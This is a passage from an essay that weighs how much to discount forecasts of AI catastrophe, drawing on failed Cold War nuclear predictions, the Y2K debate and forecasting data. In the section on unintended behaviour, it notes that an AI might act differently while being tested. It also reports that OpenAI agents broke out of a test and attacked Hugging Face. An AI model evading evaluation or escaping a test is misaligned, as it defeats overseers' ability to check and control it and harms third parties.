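Even f is hard to estimate, because Mueller's collection leaves out the people who did not raise an alarm. But for proliferation, Tetlock's data allow a rough estimate of both rates. If a probability above 50% counts as an alarm, his experts raised alarms in 51 of the 75 forecasts (68%) about countries that went on to meet his standard within the period. For countries that did not, they raised alarms in only 15 of roughly 800 forecasts (about 2%). At those rates, an alarm would raise a 5% estimate to about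 65%.

Forecasts of AI catastrophe deserve far less trust than that. Many of the 800 forecasts concerned countries such as Sweden, where it was easy to avoid a false alarm, and all the correct alarms concerned India, Pakistan or North Korea. An estimate of around 10%, like those quoted from Hinton and Hubinger, would not count as an alarm by this definition. But the data do show that people whose job was to assess nuclear dangers did not raise alarms indiscriminately.

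Some sceptics start from how often past warnings of catastrophe came true. Suppose experts had warned of twenty separate catastrophes and none had occurred. A rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which gives the next warning a 1 in 22 chance, or about 4.5%, of coming true. The rule is crude, but it shows that even twenty failed warnings in a row would not justify a probability close to zero.

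Warnings about AI, like Mueller's seventy predictions, are far from independent, so counting them overstates the evidence. AI forecasters read one another and rely on many of the same arguments. If each warning were independent and had the weak effect of the 60% row, ten of them would raise a 5% estimate to about 75%. Anyone who treats the seventy failures as little more than one should also treat agreement among a hundred AI researchers as much less than a hundred pieces of evidence.

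### Certainties and probabilities

The worst nuclear forecasts were stated as certainties, but most forecasts of AI catastrophe are not. Snow was certain of disaster and was wrong, which is a strong reason to distrust people who claim to be sure but only a weak reason to distrust Hinton's 10% estimate. This is probably the most important reason to discount forecasts of AI catastrophe less.

It does not protect everyone who warns about AI. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have both long worked on the risks of advanced AI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title is a conditional forecast made with near certainty, much like Snow's. Snow presented a choice between an agreement and a disaster, and left out the middle course that governments took. A reader could reasonably ask whether AI also has a middle course that Yudkowsky and Soares have underrated, such as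 partial controls that work well enough.

### Human decisions and unintended behaviour

Forecasters of nuclear war mostly overestimated how willing leaders would be to start one. Kennedy and Khrushchev both had good reasons to avoid a war, and each had to give an order before a planned attack could begin. The kind of AI catastrophe that Hubinger and Hinton fear could happen without anyone wanting it, if a system pursued its goals in a way its developers did not intend. The caution of Cold War leaders is therefore weaker evidence about AI, which is another reason to discount forecasts of AI catastrophe less.

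People would still make many of the decisions that led to an AI catastrophe, including whether to build the system, what to connect it to and when to shut it down. Leaders who were careful with nuclear weapons might be careful with AI too. But the danger is harder to see with AI, and the temptation is greater. A company that releases a powerful AI system can expect large profits if nothing goes wrong, while a leader who launched a nuclear attack faced almost certain ruin.

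Snow's forecast is a closer match for unintended harm from AI because he also feared accidents. It failed partly because engineers designed bombs that would not produce a nuclear explosion in a crash. This supports Pinker's view that people build safeguards into dangerous machines, and it strengthens the case for discounting forecasts of AI catastrophe. However, an AI system, unlike a bomb, might behave differently because someone is testing it. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Pinker's argument that nobody would hand over control to a system without testing it depends on the tests being safe and revealing what the system will do later.

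Nuclear weapons mostly sit in storage, while people run AI systems constantly. This creates many more chances for something to go wrong, but also to learn from small failures, which forecasters of sudden catastrophe may underrate.

### Warnings that changed what happened

In the calculation above, a false alarm is a warning about a danger that was never real. A prediction that failed because the warning led governments to remove a real danger is not a false alarm. If enough of the nuclear warnings were of this kind to reduce f from 60% to 45%, a new warning would raise a 5% estimate to about 9.5%, instead of 7%.

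The nuclear record offers only modest evidence for such an adjustment, because neither Kennedy's warning nor Snow's speech seems to explain much of the gap between forecast and outcome. The adjustment therefore reduces the discount only slightly.

Pinker and Torres have the same disagreement about Y2K. The world spent about $100 billion repairing software, and Pinker thinks most of it was unnecessary because many countries and small businesses made no preparations and had no trouble. Torres points out that Pinker's own source, a short *New York Times* article with a video, reported that some of the concerns were legitimate. According to a US Senate report cited in the video, government and industry had averted a crisis, though they might have overspent by 30%.

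Pinker has the better kind of evidence on the Y2K bug, because he can compare those who prepared with those who did not. The comparison is imperfect, since countries that did nothing may have depended less on old computers or benefited from repairs made elsewhere. Nobody can make a similar comparison for nuclear war, because there was only one Cold War.

Alarms can also do harm. Pinker argues that fear of a "missile gap", a nonexistent Soviet lead in missiles, set off the arms race of the 1960s, and that warnings about exotic dangers distract people from climate change and nuclear war. He also cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, in which most respondents who expected their way of life to end within a century agreed that they had to concentrate on looking after themselves and the people they loved. Torres replies that fear can also motivate people, and that it led Torres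 to work on these dangers. Pinker's arguments are reasons to be careful about issuing and acting on warnings, but they are not evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

### Famous failures and forgotten ones

Many of the nuclear predictions that people still quote became famous because they were confident and wrong. This makes forecasters look worse than they were, which is a good reason to discount forecasts of AI catastrophe less. For example, Kennedy gave his frightening figures at a press conference, while the American agencies' sober estimate of June 1963 was secret.

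Reporters who cover AI also tend to choose striking quotations, so readers may overestimate how worried researchers are. Using surveys for both subjects avoids this problem. Survey forecasts of nuclear attack, such as Lugar's, were much less wrong than the famous forecasts, so they justify a smaller discount on forecasts of AI catastrophe.

A list of failed warnings also leaves out failed reassurances. In *Enlightenment Wars*, published in January 2019, Pinker called an artificial general intelligence that would displace humans "a sci-fi fantasy". He wrote that a translation network could not paraphrase sentences or answer questions about them, and that many experts, including Hinton, believed such networks had hit a wall. Within a few years, language models built from the same kind of network could do both, and Hinton now thinks AI might kill everyone. None of this shows that a catastrophe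 is coming, but anyone who discounts people who warn of one because of their past errors should also discount people who have been wrong in their reassurances.

### Different forecasters

Snow, a novelist, and Russell, a philosopher, never worked on the bomb, whereas many of the people now warning about AI build the systems they fear. The two men's errors in the 1950s and 1960s are therefore weak evidence about the judgment of AI engineers in 2026. This difference matters less if Pinker is right about what caused those errors, because availability and negativity biases affect everyone.

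In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the participants who were most worried about AI also tended to worry more about other catastrophes. This is some evidence for his view and strengthens the case for discounting forecasts of AI catastrophe.

Technical experts can still make poor forecasts. The scientists on Franck's committee predicted the Soviet bomb much better than they predicted war. AI researchers may likewise understand what their systems will soon be able to do without knowing how governments, companies and the public will respond. Some also have an interest in making the technology sound powerful, and others in making it sound safe, so it is hard to tell which way their motives bias the estimates.

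### How large a discount

The nuclear record gives more reason to doubt forecasts of a new capability's consequences than forecasts of the capability itself. Suppose someone puts the chance of very powerful AI at 50% and the chance of catastrophe if it arrives at 20%, which makes 10% overall. Halving the second figure because of the nuclear record would reduce the total to 5%. But if recent progress also persuaded the same person to raise the first figure to 80%, the total would be 8%. A reader who simply halved the original total could miss the effect of that progress.

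Past errors about proliferation give a rough idea of how large the discount might be. Forecasts of the number of new nuclear states were too high by a factor ranging from about 1.3, for Tetlock's experts, to roughly four or more, for Kennedy and for Lugar's respondents. No similar factor can be calculated for nuclear war, because the actual number of wars was zero.

These factors come from counts of countries, so applying them to the probability of a single catastrophe is only an illustration. Dividing Hubinger's 10% by 1.3 gives about 8%, and dividing it by four gives 2.5%. Even 2.5% within ten years would be more than six times the 0.38% chance of extinction by AI before 2100 that the superforecasters gave in 2022.
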